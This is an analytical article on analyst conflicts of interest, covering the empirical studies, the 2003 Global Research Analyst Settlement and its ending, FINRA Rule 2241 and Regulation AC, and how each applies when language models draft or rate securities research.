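# Conflicts of interest when AI systems act as financial research analysts

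## What research analysts do, why their advice can be biased, and where AI now does the work

A research analyst studies companies and publishes opinions on whether their securities are worth buying. These opinions usually appear in a research report, a written analysis of a security or its issuer with enough information for a reader to base an investment decision on. Reports on shares normally carry a rating, such as buy, hold or sell, and most add a target price and an earnings forecast. Securities regulators watch this work closely because the firms that employ analysts often make money when the opinion is favourable. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write answers to written requests, can now do much of this work.

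### Who produces research, and who pays

Sell-side analysts work for brokerages and investment banks and publish research for the firm's clients. Clients seldom pay for reports directly, but they pay commissions when they trade. In the 1990s, the period of the best-known studies, the fees that corporate customers paid the bank for raising capital also helped fund research. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) described how this funding affected analysts' pay. Part of their pay depended on reputation, especially their ranking in *Institutional Investor* magazine's yearly poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. The rest depended on revenue, and the revenue easiest to trace to an individual analyst came from underwriting, the business of selling a company's new shares to the public. Analysts who contributed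 to underwriting deals could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not.

Buy-side analysts work for investors, such as fund managers. Their recommendations stay inside the firm, which gains when the picks do well and loses when they do badly. *The Stock Selection and Performance of Buy-Side Analysts* (Groysberg, Healy and colleagues, 2012) compared analysts at one large investment firm with sell-side analysts from mid-1997 to 2004 and found that the buy-side analysts' recommendations were less optimistic. The evidence comes from only one buy-side firm, but the result is what one would expect from the difference in pay.

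Independent research firms do no investment banking and earn their money from subscriptions or, in some cases, commissions. Between 1996 and mid-2003, the buy recommendations of securities firms without a banking business beat those of investment banks by about 8 percentage points a year, according to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*. The banks did better on holds and sells, by about 4 points. So the banks' analysts did not lack skill, but investors had reason to doubt their buy recommendations.

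### Where the pressure comes from

A conflict of interest is a lasting incentive, unrelated to the evidence, to prefer one answer. It may or may not distort a given report. An analyst whose bank is seeking a company's business can honestly and correctly conclude that the company's shares are undervalued.

Regulators have pursued the conflict created by banking fees hardest. A company choosing a bank to take it public wants favourable coverage afterwards. Michaely and Womack cite surveys in which about 75% of executives whose companies went public in the 1990s called the quality of the bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst key factors in the choice. Banks knew this, and a Morgan Stanley memo that reached the *Wall Street Journal* in 1992 set out a policy for the whole firm, including research: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

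Commissions also push analysts toward buy ratings, because brokers earn them on both purchases and sales but a buy rating has a larger audience. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, point out that anyone can act on a buy rating, whereas mostly existing shareholders can act on a sell rating. Other investors would have to sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less), which is costly and made up only about 10% of New York Stock Exchange volume from 1994 to 2001.

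Analysts also need company managers to take their calls, and a manager may be slow to call back an analyst who has just recommended selling the company's stock. Finally, an analyst who owns a stock gains from anything that raises its price, including the analyst's own report.

### The evidence on human analysts

The simplest sign of bias is that analysts rarely issue sell ratings. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, a weekly publication of the data company FactSet, counted 12,924 ratings on stocks in the S&P 500 index in early September 2026, of which 59.2% were buys, 35.9% holds and 4.9% sells. That is about twelve buys for every sell, which is hard to reconcile with the common definition of a buy as a stock that will do better than the market or its sector. The preference for buys is not fading. *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies* (Butters, 2026) reports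 that the five-year average share of buys was 55.8% in June 2026, and that May had ended with the highest share since at least 2010.

The share of buy recommendations has changed a good deal over time. Reuven Lehavy and three colleagues examined 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokers, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). Near the top of the late-1990s boom, 74% were buys and 2% were sells. By the end of June 2003, 42% were buys and 17% were sells. The share of buys fell fastest in the second half of 2002, when a new rule began to require every report to show what percentage of the firm's ratings were buys, holds and sells. Lehavy acknowledged that a falling market and a worsening economy also played a part. Buy recommendations from brokers who rarely issued them outperformed those from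 brokers who issued them most often by an average of half a percentage point a month.

The scarcity of sell recommendations does not prove that banking caused the optimism, because analysts might simply prefer to cover companies they like, or be swayed by a rising market. Michaely and Womack found a cleaner test in companies that had just gone public, where the underwriter is easy to identify. They took 391 US companies that listed their shares in 1990 and 1991 and collected brokers' recommendations on them over the following year. Only three of the 360 recommendations were sells, and none of those came from an underwriter. There were 214 buys, 112 from the bank that had led the offering and 102 from other brokers. They then compared each recommended stock's performance with that of companies of similar size.

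| Average return relative to companies of similar size | Buy from the lead underwriter | Buy from another broker |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months after it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The top row suggests that underwriters tended to issue buy ratings when a client's shares were falling. Investors seem to have partly recognized this, since share prices rose less after underwriters' buy ratings than after other brokers', though this difference is only marginally significant. They did not discount the underwriters' ratings enough, because over the following year the underwriters' picks did 18 percentage points worse than the other brokers' picks. Controlling for company size, timing and industry reduced the gap only to 15.5 points. For 12 of 14 brokers, recommendations on other banks' offerings also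 outperformed recommendations on their own.

One explanation for the bias is that analysts are dishonest. Another is that a company picks the bank that likes it best, so the winning bank's analyst sincerely favors the company from the start and interprets each new fact in that light. Michaely and Womack could not tell from price data which explanation was right, so they asked professionals. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose the first explanation, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. Opinions are weak evidence of motive, but the bankers were answering against their own interest.

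Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, summarised a later study with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that compared each analyst's rating with the median rating on the same stock between 1998 and 2009. The study counted debt underwriting and merger advice, as well as share offerings, as ties between a bank and the company being rated. Analysts whose employers had such ties gave more favourable ratings than their peers, and they continued to do so after 2003 at the large banks that were not part of that year's settlement with regulators.

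Analysts may sincerely like the companies their employers serve, so Agrawal and Chen avoided looking at which bank served which company. They compared 110,493 recommendations by 4,089 analysts from 1994 to 2003 with the shares of each employer's revenue that came from banking and from commissions. Ratings were more favorable when either share was higher, but the effects were modest. Raising the banking share by one standard deviation, about 12 percentage points, increased the chance of an above-median rating by about 6% of its usual level. A one-standard-deviation rise in the commission share increased it by about 1%.

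They also disagree with Michaely and Womack about the harm. In their data, prices rose less after an upgrade from a heavily conflicted analyst and fell further after a downgrade from one, as they would if investors knew about the conflict and corrected for it. Returns over the next year were unrelated to the size of the conflict. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because new listings are the stocks that investors know least about, and a firm-wide revenue share is a rough measure of what one analyst stands to gain from one company. Prices also mostly reflect trading by professionals, so a private customer who takes a buy rating at face value could still lose money even if the market as a whole corrects for the conflict.

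*Conflict or Credibility* goes further and defends the practice, arguing that favourable research from a company's own bank was a believable way to convey good inside news that was too legally risky to put in a prospectus. The underperformance that Michaely and Womack measured counts against this, at least for new listings. In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2003) used 16,625 US debt and equity offerings to test whether optimism even won banks business. According to Agrawal and Chen's account of the team's published findings, optimistic ratings did not generally help a bank win a place in a deal, except as a junior partner where a commercial bank led. The incentive can still bias advice if people inside the bank believe that optimism will win business.

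### Three ways AI does the work

In *Identification of the Most Frequently Asked Questions in Financial Analyst Reports*, Pop and Spörer (2024) sorted the 4,964 sentences in 72 reports by the question each one answered. About 52% of the questions could be answered from the company's own published documents and 24% from financial databases. The remaining quarter, which included the rating, target price and risk assessment, needed judgment. The study tested GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are long out of date, so the share of questions that AI could answer is better read as a minimum.

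The classic studies found bias in analysts' ratings, so it matters whether an AI model only gathers facts or also chooses the rating. A model that only gathers facts can still bias a report by leaving things out, but it has less room to do so than one that decides between buy and sell.

AI now enters the process in three ways, which differ mainly in who is responsible for the opinion. In the first, AI-assisted research, an analyst uses a model to read, summarise or draft, then publishes under their own name. In *An Evolving Landscape* (2024), a podcast from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, Andrew McElduff described firms using tools to summarise companies' annual filings or quarterly earnings calls. At that time, just over 100 firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, and most of them relied on outside vendors. That reliance makes it important to distinguish the developer,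 which trains a model, from the deployer, which puts it into a product and sets its instructions. A bank that buys its summarising tool is a deployer, and may know little about how the developer trained the model.

A broker can also let a model answer its customers directly, with no analyst in between. The broker, as deployer, writes the system prompt, the instructions that the customer normally does not see. Brokers began with modest uses. Haime Workie of FINRA gave the example of customers asking a voice assistant for an account balance. A balance is a fact, but the same customer could as easily ask whether to sell shares in the account, and an answer to that starts to resemble research. Few brokers were ready to go that far in early 2024. McElduff most often heard from firms that they were keeping customer information out of these systems altogether.

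Finally, the advice can come from outside the brokerage business, either from a general chatbot that anyone can ask about a stock or from an independent vendor that sells machine-written opinions. Such vendors existed before language models. Pop and Spörer mention Zacks, a research company for private investors that uses templates to update its company profiles automatically. A general model can also judge whether a stock is worth buying. Papasotiriou and Reynolds (2024), of J.P. Morgan's AI research group, tested this in *AI in Investment Analysis*. They told GPT-4 in a system prompt to act as a financial analyst, gave it accounts, prices and news for S&P 500 companies, and had it rate each stock from strong sell to strong buy. They counted a rating as correct if the stock's later return fell in the matching fifth of the index. By that measure, the model did better than the human analysts.

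The paper opens with a disclaimer that it is not a product of the bank's Research Department and that nobody should take it as investment research. An investor might read a rating from an experiment elsewhere in the bank the same way as one from the Research Department.

### A bias that serves the deployer and a bias that serves nobody

Using an AI model instead of a human analyst removes some conflicts of interest, because a model owns no shares and does not need to stay on good terms with a company's managers. The conflicts created by banking fees and commissions remain, because the firm deploying the model still earns that money. A broker could instruct its chatbot to speak well of companies whose shares the broker is underwriting, and a customer who cannot see the system prompt would be unlikely to notice.

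AI analysts can also have a kind of bias with no close human counterpart. Models learn from text, and much financial text is written by companies describing themselves and by analysts who seldom recommend selling. A model may therefore lean towards optimism or towards famous companies, even though no one at the broker asked for this and no one profits from it. Human analysts had sincere biases too, as Michaely and Womack acknowledged, but an underwriter's analyst was sincerely enthusiastic about the bank's own clients, which brought the bank some benefit. There is no reason to expect a bias from training to favour the deployer's clients.

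The tests in the classic studies can help distinguish bias that comes from the deployer's interest from bias that comes from the model's own leaning. If the deployer's interest is the cause, the advice should favor its clients over other companies, as it did at 12 of Michaely and Womack's 14 brokers, or become more optimistic as the deployer earns more from banking, as Agrawal and Chen found. If the model's leaning is the cause, the same tilt should appear even at a broker with no banking business. In practice the two can overlap. A broker that earns its money from commissions gains from a model that rates most stocks favorably, and has little reason to correct the optimism even though it never requested it.

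The law on analysts' conflicts developed in response to bias that serves the firm issuing the research, which for an AI analyst is the deployer. Its main tools separate bankers from the people who write research and make firms disclose who pays them. These do little about bias that a model picks up in training, which involves no banker or fee. One exception is the 2002 rule that made brokers publish the percentages of their ratings that were buy, hold and sell. The rule applies whatever the motive behind the ratings, so it would reveal when a model rarely gives sell ratings, as it did for brokers.

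## The 2003 Global Research Analyst Settlement and the separation of research from banking

The strictest separation of bankers from analysts at the largest US banks came from a legal settlement, usually known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement. In April 2003 ten firms settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), New York's attorney general, other state regulators and the industry's own oversight bodies. Deutsche Bank Securities and Thomas Weisel Partners settled in 2004. Parts of the settlement stayed in force for more than twenty years. FINRA's Rule 2241 has now replaced it and determines how far apart a bank must keep its bankers and analysts when both use AI.

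### What the firms did and what they paid

The regulators alleged that from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later, all ten firms let bankers improperly influence analysts. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) lists further charges, which varied by firm. Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney faced the most serious one, publishing fraudulent research. Eight firms, including those three, allegedly published reports that made exaggerated claims or lacked a sound basis. UBS Warburg and Piper Jaffray allegedly took undisclosed payments for research, and five firms allegedly made such payments. Credit Suisse First Boston and Salomon Smith Barney were also charged with "spinning", in which a bank attracts business by giving company executives shares in sought-after initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first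 sale of shares to the public). The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The ten firms agreed to pay almost $1.4 billion. Penalties made up $487.5 million of this, and the firms handed back another $387.5 million in gains. A further $432.5 million went to independent research and $80 million to investor education. Salomon Smith Barney paid the most, $400 million, and Piper Jaffray the least, $32.5 million. For five years each firm also had to contract with at least three outside research providers and offer their reports to its customers for free.

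Two well-known analysts also settled. Jack Grubman, who covered telecoms at Salomon Smith Barney, paid $15 million, and Henry Blodget, who covered internet companies at Merrill Lynch, paid $4 million. Regulators barred both permanently. Cydney Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley, wondered whether these sums equaled even one year's bonus. The SEC (2003) announced that Judge William Pauley had approved the settlement on October 31, 2003.

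### How the settlement kept bankers and analysts apart

The settlement's lasting effect came from its conduct terms, or undertakings, which the SEC's *Addendum A* sets out. Research and banking became separate units with separate reporting lines and premises, and research got its own legal and compliance staff. Senior managers outside banking set the research budget. Bankers had no say in which companies analysts covered or what analysts earned, and analysts could not help to win banking business. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on the measurable quality and accuracy of their research, which the bank could judge by comparing their ratings and forecasts with those of other firms. Each bank also had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts every quarter.

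The strictest term required banks to block all communication between bankers and analysts, apart from a list of exceptions. A banker could ask for an analyst's view of a proposed deal, a company that might do one, or market trends, but only through research management or with a chaperone from the legal or compliance staff present. An analyst could start a conversation with a banker about market or industry trends on the same conditions, and only if it resembled what the analyst might tell an investing customer. Neither side could use these talks to have the analyst identify possible deals. When a bank's committee was deciding whether to take on a deal, the bank had to give analysts a chance to speak without the deal's bankers in the room.

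The settlement also covered indirect influence. The physical separation had to prevent "the intentional and unintentional flow of information" between the departments, and a bank could not knowingly do indirectly what the terms forbade it to do directly. The terms treated a "quantitative research report" differently. Such a report relied solely on statistical techniques applied to public data, with no qualitative assessment of the company's prospects, and the bank did not have to publish its ratings each quarter or have a committee review changes to them. A language model's report would rarely qualify, since it normally discusses a company's prospects.

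The parties expected these terms to end. If the SEC approved a rule expressly meant to replace one of them, the rule would apply instead. The parties also expected the SEC to agree to change any term still in force on October 1, 2008, unless it thought the change was against the public interest.

The banks later asked to end the restrictions. The SEC refused but did not object to lifting some of them, which the court did in March 2010. According to Posner's account of the order, the court dropped the terms on analysts' pay and on soliciting business because industry rules already offered comparable protection. It kept the chaperones and refused a request to let bankers ask analysts about market trends without one. Davis Polk's *Modifications to Global Research Settlement Pave Way for Chaperoned Research* describes a separate change in which the court let bankers and analysts question a company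 together before an offering, again with a chaperone.

| | Settlement in 2003 | After the 2010 changes | Rule 2241 (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Ten, and twelve from 2004 | The surviving firms | All brokers that FINRA oversees |
| Contact between bankers and analysts | Barred, with exceptions that often needed a chaperone | Largely the same | Allowed, subject to information barriers and bans on particular contacts |
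| Physical separation | Required | Required | Not named; firms choose their own barriers |
| Bankers' say in analysts' pay | Barred | Left to industry rules | Barred |
| Analysts' help in winning business | Barred | Left to industry rules | Barred, though analysts may attend some smaller companies' IPO pitches |
| Bankers' say in which companies analysts cover | Barred | Barred | Limited; research managers decide |

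### The duties in Rule 2241

FINRA replaced its older research rule with Rule 2241 in 2015, and the new rule took effect in two stages that September and December (FINRA, 2015). According to the SEC's (2015) approval order, FINRA's aims included widening firms' duty to manage conflicts and giving them some flexibility in how they complied. FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* therefore requires each firm to adopt and enforce written policies and lists what those policies must achieve, but leaves much of the detail to the firms.

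Bankers may not review or approve a report before publication, supervise analysts, or influence their pay. A firm may not pay analysts for specific banking deals or for contributing to the banking business. A committee with no bankers on it must approve each lead analyst's pay at least once a year and must consider, among other things, how the analyst's recommendations compared with the later performance of the securities. Nobody at the firm may retaliate against an analyst for an unfavorable report that might cost the firm business, and the firm may not promise favorable research to win business.

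The company that the report analyses may check facts in parts of a draft, but it may not see the summary, the rating or the target price. If the research department wants to change the rating or target price after this check, it must justify the change in writing and get approval from legal or compliance staff. The firm must keep the drafts for three years.

Rule 2241 also covers conflicts unrelated to banking. Firms must manage conflicts in the preparation, content and distribution of research, and in analysts' dealings with sales and trading staff, the companies they cover and customers. The settlement required firewalls between research and banking, and Rule 2241 extends such barriers to anyone whose judgment might be biased, including salespeople and traders. Employees themselves violate the rule if they do what their firm's policies are supposed to prevent.

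Small underwriters are exempt from several requirements, including the ban on bankers reviewing drafts, but they must still protect analysts from pressure. To qualify, a firm must have managed no more than ten deals a year on average over three years and earned no more than $5 million a year from them.

### The end of the settlement

The settling firms filed motions in June and December 2025 to end the remaining terms, according to the SEC (2025). In a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the banks argued that Rule 2241 already dealt with the same conflicts across the industry, and that a second regime for a few firms added cost without protecting investors. They also said the settlement barred harmless contacts. For example, a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public research call, listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers, or tell an analyst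 that an investor wanted an introduction.

On December 5, 2025, the SEC consented, telling the court it believed the change was in the public interest. Uyeda (2025), an SEC commissioner, gave further reasons in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*. One was that the public had never had a chance to comment on the terms, because they came from an enforcement action. Uyeda also blamed regulation for a decline in research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies. That decline is weak evidence against the settlement itself, because the settlement bound only twelve firms and Uyeda partly blamed European and British rules.

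The court approved the changes within weeks. Robert Cook reported the approval in *Time to Move On*, written after December 21, 2025 and apparently before a FINRA meeting in January 2026. Simpson Thacher predicted in *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that the practical effect might be limited, since Rule 2241 imposes many of the same obligations.

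### Levitt's objection and Cook's reply

Cook, who runs FINRA, was replying to Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman from 1993 to 2001. Levitt's 2025 opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, *The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again*, had criticized the SEC for ending the settlement. By Cook's account, Levitt considered the remaining rules inadequate and was most concerned about losing the chaperones. Levitt had long wanted a stricter separation than the settlement provided. In a January 2003 interview for Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix*, he said that the deal meant little unless banks separated research from banking completely.

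Cook answered that the settlement applied to only a few firms, whereas FINRA's rules also apply to more than 250 others that do some research. Those rules ban the most dangerous contacts outright, and firms can still use chaperones when they see a need. Cook argued that FINRA's rules are in some respects stricter than the settlement, because they require firms to manage every material conflict that affects research and forbid them from giving selected customers a report early.

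Levitt had cited an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly sought a role for the firm in a proposed IPO. Cook replied that FINRA had punished that firm under its own rules and had also punished several settlement firms over the same offering, so the settlement had not prevented misconduct at the firms it covered. The offering was probably the abandoned Toys "R" Us IPO, over which FINRA fined ten banks a total of $43.5 million in December 2014. According to Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014), no analyst attended the bankers' pitch meetings, but the analysts gave the company their views separately.

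We can learn little from the case about chaperoning, which applies to conversations between bankers and analysts, because the analysts' offense was soliciting business from the company. The court had removed the settlement's own ban on such solicitation in 2010.

Cook also noted that none of regulators' later research cases relied on the settlement. That could mean that the settlement was unnecessary or that the chaperones worked. Larocque and two colleagues still found bias after 2003 at large banks outside the settlement, even though industry-wide research rules applied to those banks too. This is the best evidence for Levitt's side, and it suggests that the settlement achieved something the general rules did not, either because its terms were stricter or because the $1.4 billion bill frightened the banks. But the study's data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241 took effect, so it cannot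 show whether the newer rule achieves the same result.

Others think the rules are still too strict. Steven Lofchie reported in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* that two SEC division directors had called the settlement a stopgap and described current rules as broader and easier to enforce. Lofchie, a lawyer, would go further and cut back or abolish the rules on analysts' pay and bankers' involvement in coverage decisions, because he thinks they discourage firms from producing research.

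### FINRA's review of its research rules

FINRA is now considering changes to Rule 2241. FINRA (2025) asked for comments on its rules for raising capital, with an original deadline of May 19, 2025. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, supported the review in *Form Meets Function*. FINRA met with member firms about the research rules in January 2026, and in April FINRA (2026) listed "streamlining research rules consistent with applicable statutes" among its current projects. FINRA (2026) reported that its board discussed possible amendments in June. According to that month's *Quarterly Regulatory Policy Agenda* (2026), FINRA staff were drafting a Regulatory Notice on the subject, which FINRA planned to publish in the third quarter.

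A notice would not change the rule, because FINRA has to file any amendment with the SEC. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publishing an amendment to approve or reject it, so the current rule will probably apply into 2027. The words "consistent with applicable statutes" also limit what FINRA can remove. According to Cook's article, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, requires information barriers between analysts and bankers. FINRA could loosen how firms set up these barriers, but it could not abolish them without Congress.

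### When bankers and analysts share an AI assistant

The settlement and Rule 2241 deal mainly with one person's influence over another, as when a banker reads a draft, sets a bonus or makes a phone call. A shared AI assistant can pass on influence without any contact between banker and analyst. Suppose a medical-device company hires a bank to run its IPO. The bank has licensed a language model from a developer and set it up as an assistant for every department. The bankers use it to prepare the offering. Some weeks after the shares start trading, the bank's analyst, who never speaks to the bankers, uses it to draft the first research report on the company. The evidence supports a hold rating, but the company may soon need to raise more money, and a buy rating would please it.

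Rule 2241 does not mention AI, so the following account of how it applies is analysis, not any regulator's position. The rule defines a research analyst as an "associated person", roughly someone who works for or controls a broker. An AI model is not a person, so it counts as a tool, and the rule's protections and duties apply to the human analyst who uses it.

The banking department could influence the report most directly through the assistant's instructions. It might add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to describe the bank's clients constructively, or supply a template on which the lowest rating is hold. Clause (b)(2) covers an instruction to favor clients, because it requires policies that prevent the use of research to favor the interests of the firm or its customers.

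Other clauses apply to the bankers' involvement only by interpretation. Clause (b)(2)(C) bars bankers from supervising or controlling analysts, and a regulator would have to decide that controlling an analyst's drafting tool amounts to controlling the analyst. Clause (b)(2)(G), which requires barriers against pressure from bankers, fits better, since an analyst who has to start from a banker's template is under a kind of pressure. The ban on bankers reviewing drafts, (b)(2)(A), doesn't cover an edit to the prompt, because the prompt exists before there is a draft to review.

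The structural clauses also do not cover an engineer who has no stake in the deal but writes an overly optimistic prompt, though clause (c)(1)(B) still requires a reasonable basis for the rating. The engineer would not count as a person able to influence the report's content, because the rule limits that description to people who must review reports or have used their authority to review or change them before publication.

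Many assistants search a firm's files and add relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. If the search covers the bankers' folders, an analyst who asks about a company's sales growth may get a figure from its confidential forecasts. Clause (b)(2)(G) covers this leak only by interpretation, because it requires barriers that insulate analysts from "review, pressure or oversight", and a leaked forecast is none of these. A regulator could also treat the leak as an interaction between analysts and people outside research, which firms must manage under (b)(1)(C). The settlement explicitly covered unintentional flows of information, but that wording is now gone. Laws on inside information would still apply.

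Information can also leak from research to banking. If a banker asks the assistant what the research department plans to publish and gets the analyst's draft, (b)(2)(A) plainly applies, since a banker is reviewing research before publication. Separate document collections for the two departments would prevent leaks in both directions. The rule doesn't address a subtler problem, which arises when a collection contains only public documents but has far more of the company's own presentations than critical material. That imbalance can make the draft too favorable even if no banker chose the documents.

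A bank can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the bank chooses. If bankers chose reports that past clients liked, the model would learn to write similar reports. No clause mentions this choice, but a regulator could still address it under (b)(1)(A), the duty to manage conflicts in the preparation of research, or treat it as pressure under (b)(2)(G). The same reasoning would apply if the bank trained the model on bankers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

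A research department that fine-tunes the model on its own old reports would fall outside these clauses, even if the analysts who wrote those reports had been too close to the bankers. The reports' optimism would remain in the data even though nobody at the bank was still pressing for it. The developer's original training is even further outside the rules, because FINRA's rules apply to brokers and their staff.

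Before the bank moves to a new version of the assistant, someone has to decide what counts as better. That standard is the nearest counterpart to an analyst's pay, because it rewards one way of writing research over another. Suppose the bank tests two versions on fifty companies, ten of them banking clients. Version A's ratings match later returns more closely, but it rates only five of the clients a buy. Version B rates nine of them a buy, and the bankers like its drafts more. If the bank chooses B, every analyst who uses the assistant will start from a more favorable draft.

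Clause (b)(2)(A) applies if the bankers score drafts of reports awaiting publication, but not if they score only test drafts. The pay clauses, (b)(2)(E) and (F), as worded, do not cover the choice of model version, because a model receives no pay. Clause (b)(2)(D) keeps bankers from setting the research budget, and it might be interpreted to apply if the banking department paid for the assistant and so chose the version.

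The hardest case involves no bankers. A bank might keep whichever version of its AI system leads customers to trade more, which would tend to favor optimism because buy ratings bring in more commission than sell ratings. The opening words of (b)(2), on favoring the firm's interests, might cover this if the bank knew why that version did better. A 2023 SEC proposal on conflicts in brokers' technology never became a rule.

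The settlement's old standard for analysts' pay would suit models well. A bank could score each version of a model on how accurate its ratings were compared with other firms' ratings, and could do so across far more companies than any one analyst covers. It would have to use recent ratings, because the model's training data may include the outcomes of older ones.

Redrafting a report can change its rating, because a model usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose the assistant rates the medical-device company a buy in one draft out of five and a hold in the others. If the drafts are independent, an analyst who asks for ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one buy (1 − 0.8¹⁰), with a persuasive explanation.

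If a banker reads the drafts and sends them back, clause (b)(2)(A) applies directly. If a sales manager does this, the same clause requires the firm to restrict or prohibit the practice, and (b)(2)(G) requires the firm to protect the analyst from the pressure. If the analyst rejects drafts without outside involvement, no structural clause applies. However, clause (b)(2) requires policies that promote research reflecting analysts' "truly held opinions", and a regulator could argue that an opinion found on the tenth try is not truly held. A similar argument could be made under Regulation AC, which requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their personal views.

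Proving any of this would require the nine rejected drafts, but Rule 2241 requires firms to keep drafts only when they have sent parts of a report to the company or other departments for fact-checking. FINRA could close this gap by requiring firms to record every rating change between machine-written drafts, though that would also burden analysts who redraft for innocent reasons.

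## Analyst certification, disclosure and supervision when AI writes the report

Regulation Analyst Certification (Regulation AC) requires analysts to certify that the opinions they publish are their own. The SEC proposed it in July 2002, after news reports that some analysts had published recommendations they did not believe, and it took effect in April 2003. It fits AI worst of the US research rules because it relies on a person to sign the certification. The disclosure rules fit better, since most of them concern the firm that publishes the report. FINRA's supervision rules apply regardless of how a firm produces its text.

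### What an analyst certifies

A research report that a broker distributes must contain two statements from the analyst. In the first, the analyst certifies that the opinions in the report match their personal views of the securities and companies it covers. In the second, the analyst states whether any of their past, present or future pay depends, even indirectly, on the specific opinions in the report. If any does, the analyst must give the source, amount and purpose of that pay and warn readers that it could have influenced the report.

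The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003), the release that adopted the rule, applies the certification to the rating as well as to the analysis behind it. A buy rating on a report that argues for selling could therefore make the certification false. A broker that distributes a report without the required statements breaks the rule. Investors cannot sue over a missing certification, but the SEC can bring a case.

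An analyst who recommends a stock they think is bad may be committing fraud whether or not they sign a certification. In January 2003 the SEC settled a fraud case against the broker Robertson Stephens, in which an analyst's published recommendations on a company contradicted what the analyst had told others privately. The SEC hoped that requiring a signature would make analysts examine the basis for their opinions more carefully. Three commenters, including the association of state securities regulators, doubted that the rule would do much for investors. Any added care from signing depends on the signer having a job and a reputation to lose, which an AI model does not have.

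Regulation AC defines a research analyst as any "natural person" who is "primarily responsible" for the content of a research report, whatever their job title. A natural person is a human being, so an AI model cannot be a research analyst under this definition, which FindLaw listed as current in January 2025. Junior analysts who help with a report do not sign the certification.

### Who signs when a model writes the substance

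Suppose a broker uses a language model to write research on 2,000 small companies that its analysts have never covered. The model reads the accounts, writes the text and picks the rating, and an employee looks over each report before publication. Regulation AC has three possible readings here. Under the first, the employee counts as the analyst and signs the certification. Under the second, the report has no analyst, so nobody has to sign. Under the third, the broker cannot publish the report because nobody can honestly certify its views. FINRA has not chosen between these readings in its guidance on AI, but the rule's wording and the SEC's release support some better than others.

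The best argument for making a human sign comes from the treatment of junior analysts. A senior analyst may sign a report that juniors largely drafted, so being "primarily responsible" for the content must mean something closer to deciding what the report concludes, not writing most of it. Similarly, when brokers asked whether an analyst could certify a report that supervisors had changed, the SEC said yes, provided the analyst still believed the final report reflected their views. An analyst who reads a model's draft, checks the evidence and agrees with the rating is in much the same position.

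This reading is strained when the human does little. The employee in the example may be able to catch a wrong revenue figure without having any opinion on whether the shares are cheap. If the broker publishes four reports a year on each company, one person working 250 days a year would have to sign 32 a day. Nobody forms that many considered opinions in a day, so an employee who certified them as personal views would be making a false statement even if every report looked reasonable.

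The responsible person might then be someone else. In the release, the SEC discussed reports generated by a firm's quantitative model. It reasoned that if an analyst's pay depends on the model's performance, the reports are a product of that analyst's subjective views, expressed through the model's design, and the analyst must certify them. By analogy, an employee who writes the system prompt, sets the criteria for a buy rating and earns a bonus when the ratings do well could be the analyst, even if their title is engineer. The analogy is imperfect because a quantitative analyst usually designs the whole formula, whereas the author of a prompt adds a few pages of instructions to a model that a developer trained.

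The argument that nobody has to certify an AI-written report rests on the rule's text. The duty applies to a report "prepared by a research analyst", and an analyst has to be a natural person. If no natural person is primarily responsible for the content, the duty does not apply.

The SEC's handling of unsigned research makes the no-duty reading hard to accept. The SEC warned that a firm could not avoid certification by taking the analysts' names off a report. Brokers also asked it to exempt research based on quantitative and technical models, because such research may not reflect any analyst's views. Instead, the SEC allowed the firm itself to certify a report that identifies no analyst because it comes from the firm's model. That permission would be pointless if reports without an analyst needed no certification. The no-duty reading would also let a broker avoid certification by removing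 people from the process, which is close to the evasion the SEC ruled out. However, the release only explains the rule, and a broker could still argue in court that the rule applies only to what its text literally covers.

The interpretation that the broker may not publish is based on another passage, in which the SEC stated that distributing a report is a violation if the analyst cannot certify it. That passage concerns an analyst who disagrees with the report, so it does not directly cover a report that has no analyst. The broker could also lawfully publish such a report through firm certification, if a language model qualifies for it.

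Whether it does is uncertain. The SEC was responding to comments about systematic models, which normally give the same answer each time they run on the same data. The firm certifies that the report accurately reflects its model, and an examiner can check this by rerunning the model. A language model's rating can change from one run to the next, so a single report may not reflect what the model usually concludes. To address this, the broker could run the model a hundred times and publish the most frequent rating with its count. The broker would also have to argue that a model it licenses from a developer is "the firm's".

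The firm's statement on pay is a bigger obstacle. The firm must certify that none of its own compensation relates, directly or indirectly, to the recommendations in the report. A research company that earns its money from subscriptions could probably certify this. A broker that earns commissions when customers act on its buy ratings, or hopes for banking fees from the companies it rates, would find it difficult. An analyst whose pay is linked to the recommendations can instead disclose the link and describe it, but the SEC did not mention this alternative for firms.

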